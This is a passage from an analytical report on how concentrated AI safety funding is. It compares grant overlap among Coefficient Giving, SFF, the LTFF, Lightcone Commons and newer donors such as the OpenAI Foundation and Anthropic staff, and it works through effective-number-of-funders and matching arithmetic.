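This pattern partly reflects which grants are easiest to trace. Public summaries of a funder's work tend to mention its large grants to well-known groups, so a partial check is more likely to find established research organizations than individuals on six-month stipends. But there are also reasons to expect overlap to vary by type of recipient, even with perfect records.

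Large research groups have had years to find several funders, and they need enough money to make the search worthwhile. Their budgets are also large enough to use grants from both a very large funder and a medium-sized one. An organization that needs $5 million a year can add $500,000 from SFF to its main grant, whereas a project that needs $50,000 may be fully funded after one successful application.

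Either funder can be the larger one for a policy group. Open Philanthropy's grant to IAPS was about twenty times SFF's recommendation, but SFF recommended $328,000 for AI Standards Lab, compared with $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, although SFF's sum also covers a partner, Holtman Systems Research. A simple count includes each group as one shared grantee, regardless of how much each funder gave.

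Public campaigners are harder to classify because many have a charity for research and education and a separate organization for political work. SFF recommended $2.9 million in 2025 for three groups that do public or legislative advocacy: the AI Policy Institute, the CAIS Action Fund and Encode. Counting the Action Fund and CAIS as one organization would make it look as if Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant had paid for lobbying. Counting them separately avoids this but hides that the same group of people benefits from both funders. For campaigners, it's best to publish both counts.

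New projects should have low overlap because they have had little time to find funders. Having a single funder is therefore much less worrying for a one-year-old organization than for one with fifty staff and a ten-year record. Comparing funders without allowing for their grantees' age would make those that specialize in new projects, such as BlueDot or the GTR AI Safety Fund, look unusually independent of Coefficient Giving. Some of their grantees will not have applied to Coefficient Giving yet.

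Three individual researchers listed by name in SFF's 2025 list (David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth) account for $690,000, or 2% of the total. A charity receives the money on behalf of each. Most individuals in the field rely on smaller sums from other sources, such as the LTFF.

The move of Coefficient Giving's career program to BlueDot will also reduce individuals' measured overlap with Coefficient Giving, even though they are no less dependent on it. Someone who would once have been Coefficient Giving's grantee now appears as BlueDot's, although Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a grant to support the program. If this person then gets money from the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, a simple comparison will show two smaller funders and no Coefficient Giving money.

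### SFF's 2026 round and the LTFF

SFF's 2026 Main Round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organizations. The average grant was about $549,000, up from $390,000 in 2025, so a typical recipient could get a larger share of its budget from SFF. These totals don't show how many of the 114 organizations also received funding from Coefficient Giving.

A match in 2026 also means something different from one in 2025, because Dustin Moskovitz now funds part of SFF's round. Manifund reports that he supplies $29.03 million, or 46%, and Tallinn supplies $34.10 million. An organization can now receive both men's money through SFF without a grant from Coefficient Giving, and one with grants from both grantmakers may be receiving Moskovitz's money twice. Comparing SFF's overlap in 2025 and 2026 will therefore be misleading unless grantmakers and ultimate donors are counted separately, since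 an increase might only show that Moskovitz now gives through two channels.

The LTFF has been too small in recent years to affect a field-wide count much. Even if each of its 20 grants in 2025 went to a different organization that Open Philanthropy also funded, the LTFF would have co-funded less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's grantees that year.

Earlier years would be more informative because the LTFF made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, so it could have been the second funder for many more people and projects. A count for that period should separate individuals from organizations. Otherwise, a few hundred small research stipends will make the overlap look very low even if the LTFF shared most of its organizational grantees with Open Philanthropy.

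### How many of Open Philanthropy's grantees have SFF money?

The share of Open Philanthropy's grantees with another funder is the more important figure for dependence, and it's harder to estimate because Open Philanthropy has so many more grants. Five of its AI safety grants from 2023 at least illustrate how the measures can differ:

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy grant, 2023 | On SFF's 2025 list? |
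|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $6.9 million | No |
| CAIS | $4.0 million | Yes |
| EleutherAI | $2.6 million | No |
| FAR AI | $460,000 | Yes |
| MATS | $245,000 | Yes |

Three of the five recipients (60%) appear on SFF's list, but they received only 33% of the money. The largest grant went to an organization that SFF didn't fund. Reporting only the number of organizations would therefore be a mistake. These grants are not a random sample, so neither percentage is an estimate for Open Philanthropy as a whole.

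In 2026, Coefficient Giving also committed about $298 million in total to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI, none of which appears on SFF's 2025 list. The list does include $276,000 for Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Even if SFF funded all of Coefficient Giving's other grantees, a large part of Coefficient Giving's money would still be going to organizations that SFF did not support in 2025.

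Smaller funders would find it hard to change this because the sums are so large. Redwood and Epoch AI will together receive about $58 million a year from Coefficient Giving. For SFF to provide even a fifth of what the two organizations receive from it and Coefficient Giving combined, it would have to give them about $14 million a year, which is 42% of everything it recommended in 2025. The same money would fund about 37 grants of SFF's average 2025 size, so a funder might reasonably leave the largest organizations to Coefficient Giving.

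### Organizations with several smaller funders

Smaller funders also share grantees with each other, which a count of Open Philanthropy's shared grantees leaves out. Astralis Foundation has funded both the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, for which SFF recommended $400,000 and $336,000 respectively in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, received $882,000 from SFF in 2023 and has also received support from the foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund. SFF recommended $103,000 for Forethought, which also has $365,000 from regrantors on Manifund.

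These combinations matter because having two smaller funders can protect an organization if either one withdraws, whether or not Coefficient Giving also funds it. A full study should therefore record every funder of each organization, not just whether it has Coefficient Giving and one other funder. It could then report how many organizations have one funder, how many have several including Coefficient Giving, and how many have several without it.

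### Dependence within a single organization

Even a complete list of an organization's funders isn't enough to tell how much it depends on one of them. Imagine an organization with five funders, one giving 80% of its income and the others 5% each. Its effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.80² + 4 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5

If all five funders gave 20% each, the effective number would be 5. An effective number of 1.5 means that, although this organization has five funders, its income is about as concentrated as if it had one and a half equal funders.

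IAPS's funding is close to the concentrated end. Open Philanthropy's $11.5 million over two years is about $5.76 million a year. With SFF's full $572,000 added, Open Philanthropy supplies 91% of the two funders' total, and the effective number of funders is 1.2. If SFF pays none of its $300,000 matching pledge, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 95% and the effective number falls to 1.1. Other donors would have to give millions of dollars to reduce this dependence much.

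IAPS counts as having two funders, but if Open Philanthropy's money stopped, SFF's entire recommendation to IAPS would replace it for about five weeks. That could help IAPS wind down more slowly or give it a little time to raise money elsewhere. Replacing Open Philanthropy's money for a full year would take 17% of SFF's 2025 round.

AI Standards Lab's funding is much more balanced. If we assume that its two grants cover the same period and that all of SFF's grant went to the Lab, Open Philanthropy supplies 38% of the combined total and the effective number of funders is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for two funders. Losing either grant would hurt, though losing SFF's would hurt more. Both grants are small enough that another funder could plausibly replace either one.

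BlueDot's chief executive wrote in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million altogether. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant in 2025 was $25.6 million, or 36% of that. Coefficient Giving's true share could be higher, because the calculation includes only one of its grants. BlueDot's effective number of funders also depends on who gave the other $45.4 million. It would be 1.9 if a single donor gave all of that money, and close to 7.7 if the money came from a very large number of small donors.

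These calculations measure money and don't show how many people decided on the grants. Three evaluators in the Freedom Track, one of the panels in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round, accounted for $538,000 of IAPS's $572,000 and $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million. SFF says its process generally favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes. This makes it easier for an unusual organization to get SFF money, but it may lose that money if one or two evaluators change their minds or leave.

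Different donors can also lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning that their wealth depends heavily on the success of AI companies. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one commenter thought the chance was probably above 10%. If that happened, both of IAPS's known funders could cut back at once, and its effective number of funders would have overstated how secure its funding was. Another commenter replied that this might not matter much, since extra safety funding could do far less good if AI progress had stalled. That seems plausible for the field as a whole, but individual organizations would still need money for salaries.

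## How much of the smaller funders' money and advice comes from the same people?

Some of the money smaller funders give away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures. The traceable amount for 2026 is roughly $45 million, which is small next to the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give, so attributing it to the couple barely changes estimates of how concentrated the funding is. Shared advice is harder to trace and probably matters more. Coefficient Giving's staff advise dozens of other donors, and several people evaluate grants for more than one funder.

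### Money that began at Open Philanthropy

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the oldest example. Open Philanthropy seems to have supplied slightly less of its money than the common estimate of about half. In 2022, about 40% came from Open Philanthropy, about 50% from direct donations, and the rest from other institutions. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, equal to 46% of the $6.67 million the fund granted that year. If we spread that money evenly over the fund's grants, about $11,600 of a researcher's $25,000 grant came from Open Philanthropy, although the LTFF's own managers chose the researcher.

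The LTFF was too small for this to affect the field's totals much. If we count that 46% as Open Philanthropy's, the effective number of funders among Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the LTFF in 2023 falls from 2.1 to 2.0.

The research organization FAR AI also makes grants. Its page *Grantmaking* describes a program for academics and independent researchers, who must be nominated by experts with a strong track record. A $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for the program, so its recipients have the same ultimate donor as researchers whom Open Philanthropy funds directly.

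Coefficient Giving could have funded anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the $9.15 million that BlueDot Impact had granted by 1 November 2026. Its three-year grant to BlueDot provides close to that amount each year, but the grant also pays for courses and staff, and it is only about a third of everything BlueDot has raised. BlueDot's staff also decide on applications to the career program they took over from Coefficient Giving, although much of the program's money probably still comes from Good Ventures.

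Regranting of this kind gives applicants more people to approach but does little to protect them if the original donor stops giving. In that case, someone with grants from Coefficient Giving, FAR AI and BlueDot might lose all three funders within a year or two, once the existing grants ran out.

### Moskovitz's money in SFF and Lightcone Commons

The largest case is the 2026 Main Round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in which Moskovitz supplies 46% of the money and Jaan Tallinn the rest. SFF lists how much each man gives to every grant. Both contribute to 70 of the 115 grants, and Tallinn is the only donor to the other 45. Moskovitz supplies 60% of the $48.1 million that goes to the 70 shared grants and gives more than Tallinn in 46 of them.

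An SFF grant used to give groups already funded by Open Philanthropy a second donor, but in 2026 it often doesn't. The table shows five past Open Philanthropy grantees in the 2026 round. Tallinn's amounts include his matching pledges.

| Organization | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $10,000 | $465,000 | 98% |
| FAR AI | $104,000 | $771,000 | 88% |
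| Epoch AI | $104,000 | $542,000 | 84% |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $28,000 | $20,000 | 42% |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | $492,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Total | $738,000 | $1,798,000 | 71% |

IAPS is the clearest example of a grantee whose separate funders get their money from the same donor. If we add SFF's $475,000 to one year of its Open Philanthropy grant, IAPS has an effective number of 1.2 funders but 1.0 ultimate donors, because Tallinn's $10,000 is less than one percent of the total. CAIS is at the other extreme, since all of its SFF money came from Tallinn.

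Giving through SFF does diversify who decides where Moskovitz's money goes. Twelve part-time evaluators assessed the applications in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's staff did not run the process. Some of the recommended grants also seem to be ones that Good Ventures probably would not have funded. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* gave conservative policy groups as an example of grantees that might not be a good fit for Good Ventures. A year later, Moskovitz was supplying $785,000 of the $1.04 million that SFF recommended for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

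SFF had expected the Freedom Track, one of its three panels of evaluators, to recommend $2 million to $4 million in the round. According to Manifund, the track ended up with $31.22 million, about half of the round. A grantmaker with one settled strategy would be unlikely to miss its own forecast by that much.

Moskovitz and Tallinn still have a large say, because in SFF's method, the S-Process, funders decide how far to defer to each evaluator. An evaluator whom neither man trusts has little influence. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the 2026 evaluators, describes the evaluators as competing to convince the funders. The company that runs SFF can also decline to process a grant, and in 2026 it did so for some applications that evaluators had recommended.

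Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's newer platform, has the same two large donors. Moskovitz pledged about $5 million for the first round, and $10 million over the first year if it went well. Tallinn conditionally pledged $10 million. The first tentative list totaled about $24 million, including smaller amounts from two anonymous donors, two individuals, the LTFF and its spinoff, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The site now lists about $45 million in expected grants for the round but no longer gives most funders' amounts. Moskovitz's share could range from 11%, if he kept to his pledge, to 57%, if he supplied all of the increase.

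Some of the LTFF's $2 million in that round may have come from Good Ventures and passed through three other organizations before reaching the final recipients. Good Ventures gave money through Open Philanthropy to the LTFF, which put some of its remaining funds into Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators recommended the recipients.

### The effective number of funders

If every funder in Manifund's list counts as separate, the effective number of funders for the whole field was about 1.85 in 2025 and will be 3.0 in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 figure is 2.4.

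To count by ultimate donor instead, the 2026 figures need four changes:

- Moskovitz's $29 million in SFF and $5 million in Lightcone Commons join Good Ventures' $1 billion, which makes $1,034 million.
- Tallinn's money in SFF and Lightcone Commons becomes one entry of $45 million.
- BlueDot's $11 million drops out, on the assumption that Coefficient Giving's totals already include it.
- The LTFF's $2 million in Lightcone Commons and about $3 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gives through Manifund each count only once.

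The total falls to $1,836 million, Moskovitz and Tuna supply 56% of it, and the effective number is 2.8. This calculation treats each pooled fund, such as Longview Philanthropy's or AISTOF's, as if it had one donor. The alternatives below show that most of the remaining uncertainty does not come from regranting.

| Assumption for 2026 | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Each funder counts separately | 3.0 |
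| Each ultimate donor counts once | 2.8 |
| The same, with every pooled fund split among many small donors | 2.9 |
| The same as the 2.8 case, with $150 million of biosecurity grants removed from Coefficient Giving's total | 3.1 |
| The same as the 2.8 case, with four large planned budgets cut to cautious estimates | 2.0 |
| The same as the 2.8 case, with Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation counted as one donor | 1.8 |

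The four planned budgets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic. Whether these funders spend as planned matters far more than how we count Moskovitz's money in SFF. Even if he supplied the whole increase in Lightcone Commons, the 2.8 figure would fall only to 2.7.

The pooled funds make so little difference because the effective number is calculated from squared shares. Moskovitz and Tuna's 56% accounts for 89% of the sum of squares, so splitting the other donors into smaller pieces has almost no effect. The field could gain many small donors and still look nearly as concentrated by this measure, because with Moskovitz and Tuna at 56%, the effective number couldn't exceed 3.2 however many people gave the rest.

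The 1.8 figure is relevant to a donor who worries about AI companies losing value, which could hurt the OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn and Moskovitz at the same time. It treats the three as a single donor. That assumption is too strong, because a fall in AI shares wouldn't hurt them all equally, but it shows how the apparent diversity of funding would change if they cut back together.

### Coefficient Giving's advice to other donors

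In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it advised over 20 individual donors who were giving significant amounts to AI safety. In May 2026 its employee Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* about "dozens" of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars available for philanthropy. In late October Coefficient Giving announced a managing director to oversee the expansion of its advisory work.

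Donors who give at least $250,000 a year can ask Coefficient Giving for a custom list of grants every quarter or year. Its staff also help evaluate opportunities that donors find themselves. In AI safety, the staff usually advise donors on independent gifts instead of pooling the money, partly because policy groups benefit from donors who fit their politics or country. For example, a group working on European policy is better off with donors who are identifiably European.

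This arrangement has the opposite effect to Moskovitz's money in SFF, because it adds new donors whose options come from Coefficient Giving's staff. Suppose twenty outside donors give $10 million each on Coefficient Giving's advice in 2026, on top of the amounts in Manifund's table. The effective number of donors would rise from 2.8 to 3.5. But if we group the money by who chooses the recipients, and assume the twenty donors always follow the advice, the effective number would fall from 3.0 to 2.7. The $200 million would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on Coefficient Giving's judgement.

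Real donors can reject a suggestion, so the second figure overstates the effect. The advice can also correct for the preferences of Coefficient Giving's main donor, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says its staff sometimes find outstanding grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make, and they can take those to another donor. The organizations involved benefit from the new donor even though Coefficient Giving found them, but organizations that the staff themselves don't like gain nothing.

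Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview and AISTOF, which it describes as independent of it. That is probably a fair description of their grant decisions. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and it writes that it was glad AISTOF was already funding some of that work. Because it is admitting a mistake, this is more credible than a general statement that it welcomes independent funders. Still, the referrals give Longview and AISTOF an advantage over organizations that Coefficient Giving doesn't name to new donors.

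### People who work for several funders

Hazell (March 2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide specialize in AI safety grantmaking, so some overlap between funders is almost unavoidable.

At least four of Lightcone Commons' fifteen confirmed evaluators have worked for other funders in the list. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in SFF four times. Scott Alexander has also evaluated grants for SFF. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh advises it part-time. Several of the LTFF's outgoing managers planned to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

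Both platforms also use the S-Process, which Habryka says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he originally built. He now thinks SFF has been averse to risk and too opinionated about which grants it allows. A group that SFF's management refuses to deal with might therefore do better at Lightcone Commons. But if Mowshowitz and Alexander both dislike a group, it loses two potential supporters on each platform.

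Evaluators at Lightcone Commons also have a financial reason to appeal to the largest donors. Funders choose whose recommendations to follow, and *Lightcone Commons* (2026), an evaluator's account of what they funded and why, says evaluators receive 2% of any money that a funder directs through their list. On a $10 million allocation, that is $200,000. If Tallinn and Moskovitz provide most of the money, the evaluators those two trust will be paid the most. That may simply reward good judgement, but it makes fifteen evaluators less independent than fifteen separate funders would be. Funders can avoid this by choosing organizations directly or bringing their own evaluators, as *Introducing Lightcone Commons* points out.

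At other funders, the shared people are advisers. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program has a five-person advisory board that includes JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, and Percy Liang, a Stanford professor. Open Philanthropy funded Liang's work on a cybersecurity test for AI models. Zhang can influence three sources of funding if we count the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which both AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences support.

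The Alignment Project is another case of many donors relying on one selection process. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, and the other backers include Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute. UK AISI reports receiving over 800 applications and shortlisting 101. Rejected applicants lost access to the entire £27 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has asked grantees for advice on other applicants. According to its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, outside organizations gave opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026. Nine took part, and the four whose names are public are CAIS, FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first three received money in the same round, and CAIS, FAR AI and the Berkeley center have also received grants from Open Philanthropy. Their opinions were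 not binding and covered only the grants that SFF's staff found most debatable. But a campaign group with an unusual approach might reasonably worry about being judged by better-established organizations seeking money from the same donors.

Staff numbers roughly show how concentrated these judgements are. Manifund estimates how many people work on AI safety at each of its thirteen funders, including a share of support staff. Of about 140 people in total, 75 (54%) are at Coefficient Giving. The effective number of funders by staff is 3.1, almost the same as by money. The estimate leaves out SFF's and Lightcone Commons' part-time evaluators, so it probably makes decisions look a little too concentrated. On the other hand, it treats staff at different funders as independent even when they share advisers.

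### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is clearly a new donor, because its wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, not from Moskovitz or Tallinn. It planned to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across health, jobs, AI resilience and other programs, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. By late September, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all programs and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund cites from Inside Philanthropy. Only part of that money is for AI safety.

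The foundation also has its own decision-makers, although they are few and some come from other funders. Manifund could find three named people in the AI resilience program, one of them a specialist in biological risks. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, joined the foundation in July. TNW reports that the foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for disease prevention, and that the two organizations compare notes. The foundation may still make different grants from Coefficient Giving, but if three people have to give away $250 million a year, they will need outside advice, and most of the experienced advisers already work for another funder.

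The larger concern is independence from OpenAI, whose co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the AI resilience program. An organization that audits OpenAI would gain a second donor by accepting the foundation's money, but one with an interest in the audit's findings. Good Ventures may be the safer source for such an organization, even though it already supplies most of the field's money.

### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

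All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates that, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion. That is nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. Other employees have made smaller pledges, and a share sale of up to $6 billion that opened in February let some of them turn shares into cash without waiting for a stock market listing.

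Most of the wealth still depends on a stock market listing. Transformer expected one within about a year, and TNW later described Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings as planned but not complete. A grantee would be unwise to budget for this money yet.

TNW cites an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to about $37 billion, and under 3% of that annual total would match Coefficient Giving's planned AI grants for 2026. Ransohoff's annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, and it could just as easily shrink if valuations fell.

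So Anthropic's staff would add many new donors, but they would hold shares in the same company. Hundreds of employees giving $1 million each would look very diverse by the effective number, yet a collapse in Anthropic's share price could affect all of them in the same month. The money would be more secure if donors sold shares early and put the cash in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, because their gifts would then not depend on the next year's valuation.

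Whether these donors would bring new judgement depends on who advises them. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, names Coefficient Giving, Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers that could attract their money. Astralis probably doesn't belong on that list, because it refuses donations from employees of major AI companies. The Effective Institutions Project is also connected to the existing donors, since SFF's 2026 round recommended about $2.2 million for it, of which $1.7 million is Moskovitz's money.

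Some Anthropic employees also have close personal ties to Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. People with this background might turn to Coefficient Giving because they already know and trust it. Unlike most wealthy donors, they may also know enough about AI safety to disagree with its staff.

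A different risk is that Anthropic's staff avoid funding groups that threaten the company. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of this money. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that review AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares can still hope for donations from people who do.

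Coefficient Giving faces the same suspicion. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused it of not funding her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz's money reached a related group, PauseAI Global, through SFF, which recommended $480,000 from him and $1.02 million from Tallinn. This shows that money given through other evaluators can reach critics of AI companies, though it doesn't settle why Coefficient Giving declined to fund PauseAI US. Anthropic's staff could also give their own money through other evaluators.

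### Many donors and few kinds of policy group

New donors with new advisers could still fund the same few organizations. Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that this is likely in American AI policy when employees of AI companies become rich. In his view, Washington has only a handful of advocacy groups that could use the money quickly, and most of them follow one political strategy.

Leicht's main example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would apply a version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI nationwide and strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the bill, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks these groups made a defensible bet that they would get a better deal later.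 They had also built a very broad coalition, including labor unions and child safety groups, to protect state laws, and most of its members would never have accepted the exchange.

Leicht worries that nobody with comparable money was making the opposite bet. A politician who wanted strong rules for frontier AI but disagreed with the coalition on other questions had little support. New donors who share that politician's view will find few groups to fund. They may give to the existing organizations anyway, which could attract a backlash against visible AI money, or they may give nothing. Leicht wants donors to build other groups before the new money arrives.

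The measures used for donors and decision-makers wouldn't detect concentration among recipients. Suppose fifty people each independently decide to give $2 million to AI policy, but only two advocacy groups are large enough to accept the money. The effective number of donors is 50, but the effective number of recipients is at most 2. If both groups misjudge Congress, having many independent donors won't help.

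Leicht admits that he liked the draft bill and that it probably wouldn't have passed, so his example is weak evidence that the existing strategy lost the field a good law. His point about the shortage of different groups is stronger, and Coefficient Giving's view that policy groups need backers suited to their own politics supports it. But political groups can cancel one another out in a way that research groups usually don't. If one donor pays for advertisements supporting a bill and another pays for advertisements opposing it, the field is more diverse but may have achieved nothing. Someone who thinks the current coalition is right to wait for a better law has good reason not to fund its rivals, even if there are few of them.

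## How does one funder's grant change what others give?

A grant from a smaller funder can lead Coefficient Giving to give the same organization more money, or less. Some organizations won't take more than a certain share of their budget from one source, so every dollar they raise elsewhere lets them accept more from Coefficient Giving. Others already have as much money as they can use. When they get a new grant, Coefficient Giving can cut its own and spend the money on something else. This displacement, which effective altruists often call "funging", leaves the organization with no more money than before.

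GiveWell publicly worked through this problem in 2014 and 2015, while advising Good Ventures on grants to global health charities. Good Ventures had much the same options then as Coefficient Giving has in AI safety today.

### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap if the other didn't. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they have reason to give the charity nothing and support another one instead. Both therefore do best by keeping quiet and waiting. Effective Altruism Concepts' *philanthropic coordination* points out that, in the worst case, each gives to a second choice and the charity they both like best gets nothing. GiveWell's ideal was for Alice and Bob to tell each other the truth and each pay half.

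GiveWell and Good Ventures announced Good Ventures' grants to GiveWell's top charities before the giving season began. Good Ventures was giving these charities a bit more than all individual donors combined, so it could easily have waited until after December, when individuals do most of their giving, and filled whatever gaps were left. If it had, a $1,000 donation to one of the charities would simply have reduced Good Ventures' grant by $1,000. GiveWell accepted this displacement only when a charity was clearly going to receive as much money as it could use.

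A donor told GiveWell about a planned gift of $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have steered $1 million less to SCI, and the gift would have added nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had not told GiveWell until the giving season ended, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell compromised on a target of $6.8 million, so half of the gift was extra money for SCI and half displaced other people's donations.

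GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) described three policies Good Ventures could adopt. It could fill whatever gap other donors left, so each extra dollar from an individual would reduce Good Ventures' grant by a dollar. It could match individual gifts, so each extra dollar would increase its grant by a dollar, but individuals would then decide how much Good Ventures gave and to whom. Or it could commit to funding a fixed share of each gap, regardless of what others did.

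GiveWell chose the fixed share, with an exception for needs it considered essential. It recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, enough to cover all $24.9 million of the essential needs and at least half the total funding needed for a longer list of good opportunities. GiveWell picked 50% largely because basing the figure on how much it expected individuals to give would have brought displacement back. It dropped the approach in 2016, when Good Ventures began setting its budget with Open Philanthropy across all its giving.

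*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that the fixed share is flawed because a gap nobody fills this year often remains next year. Suppose a charity needs $10 million once, and Good Ventures pays half of whatever remains each year. An extra $1 million from individuals this year leaves $1 million less to fund, so Good Ventures gives $500,000 less next year, $250,000 less the year after, and so on, eventually saving the full $1 million. If only half of each year's unfilled gap carries over, Good Ventures saves about a third of the $1 million. Many AI safety organizations raise money every year, so a grant that displaces nothing at first could still reduce what they get in the next round.

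Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected to treating other donors as opponents in a game, because they hadn't started holding back. He also thought that any "fair share" had to reflect how much larger Good Ventures was than GiveWell's other donors. His point about size applies to AI safety too, since a 50% share is a far smaller commitment for a funder with $1 billion than for one with $4 million.

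Some donors would keep giving even if they knew that Good Ventures would cover the gap. Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes from a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali describe this as "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from contributing personally. GiveWell also expected that most individuals wouldn't notice displacement unprompted, but it didn't want its recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them. Professional grantmakers are much more likely to notice.

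Good Ventures can still give away money that another donor displaces. It was investing most of its resources for later, so *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?* (2013) treats displacing its money as one way to invest for future giving. That may suit a donor who trusts Good Ventures' future judgement, but it achieves very little for a donor who wants AI safety to depend less on that judgement, because Good Ventures decides where the displaced money goes.

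### The arithmetic of a funding limit

Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This can create an implicit match, in which one dollar from another funder leads to about one dollar from Good Ventures.

The size of the match follows from the limit. Let *c* be the largest share that one source may supply, *E* the amount everyone else gives, and *G* Coefficient Giving's grant. Then *G* can be at most *c* × (*G* + *E*), which rearranges to:

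*G* ≤ *E* × *c* / (1 − *c*)

If Coefficient Giving's share of an organization's funding is limited to 50%, it can give one dollar for each dollar from other funders. At 40% it can give 67 cents, and at a third it can give 50 cents. A stricter limit therefore makes the organization less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but also reduces how much Coefficient Giving can add for each outside dollar.

The table applies this to an organization that can use $3 million a year, assuming that Coefficient Giving wants to fund as much of the budget as it is allowed to.

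| Others give | Coefficient Giving's grant, 50% limit | Total | Coefficient Giving's grant, 40% limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | $0.5m | $1.0m | $0.33m | $0.83m |
| $1.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m | $0.67m | $1.67m |
| $1.5m | $1.5m | $3.0m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| $1.8m | $1.2m | $3.0m | $1.2m | $3.0m |
| $2.0m | $1.0m | $3.0m | $1.0m | $3.0m |

With a 50% limit, each dollar from other donors brings in another from Coefficient Giving until the others have given $1.5 million. After that, each additional dollar only replaces one of Coefficient Giving's. A donor who gives this organization $500,000 could therefore add $1 million to its budget or add nothing, depending on how much it has already raised from others. With a 40% limit, the replacement starts once others have given $1.8 million.

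Outside money can also have no effect on how much Coefficient Giving gives. If Coefficient Giving thinks the organization deserves $400,000 and no more, neither the limit nor the size of the budget matters, and each outside dollar raises the organization's total funding by exactly one dollar.

The implicit match also applies when a funder cuts its giving. If others give $1 million under a 50% limit and one of them withdraws $300,000, the organization has to give up $300,000 from Coefficient Giving too. The limit makes losing the largest funder less damaging but doubles the loss when a smaller one leaves. The organization might relax its limit for a year. Grantees with a single funder, such as Resolution, have no such limit.

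Coefficient Giving's matching money often doesn't increase the field's total funding. If its AI budget for the year is fixed, a dollar it adds to one organization comes out of another's grant. With displacement, the dollar it saves on one organization goes to another. In both cases, the field gains only the outside donor's dollar, and Coefficient Giving's money is divided differently among organizations.

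### Why policy groups want several donors

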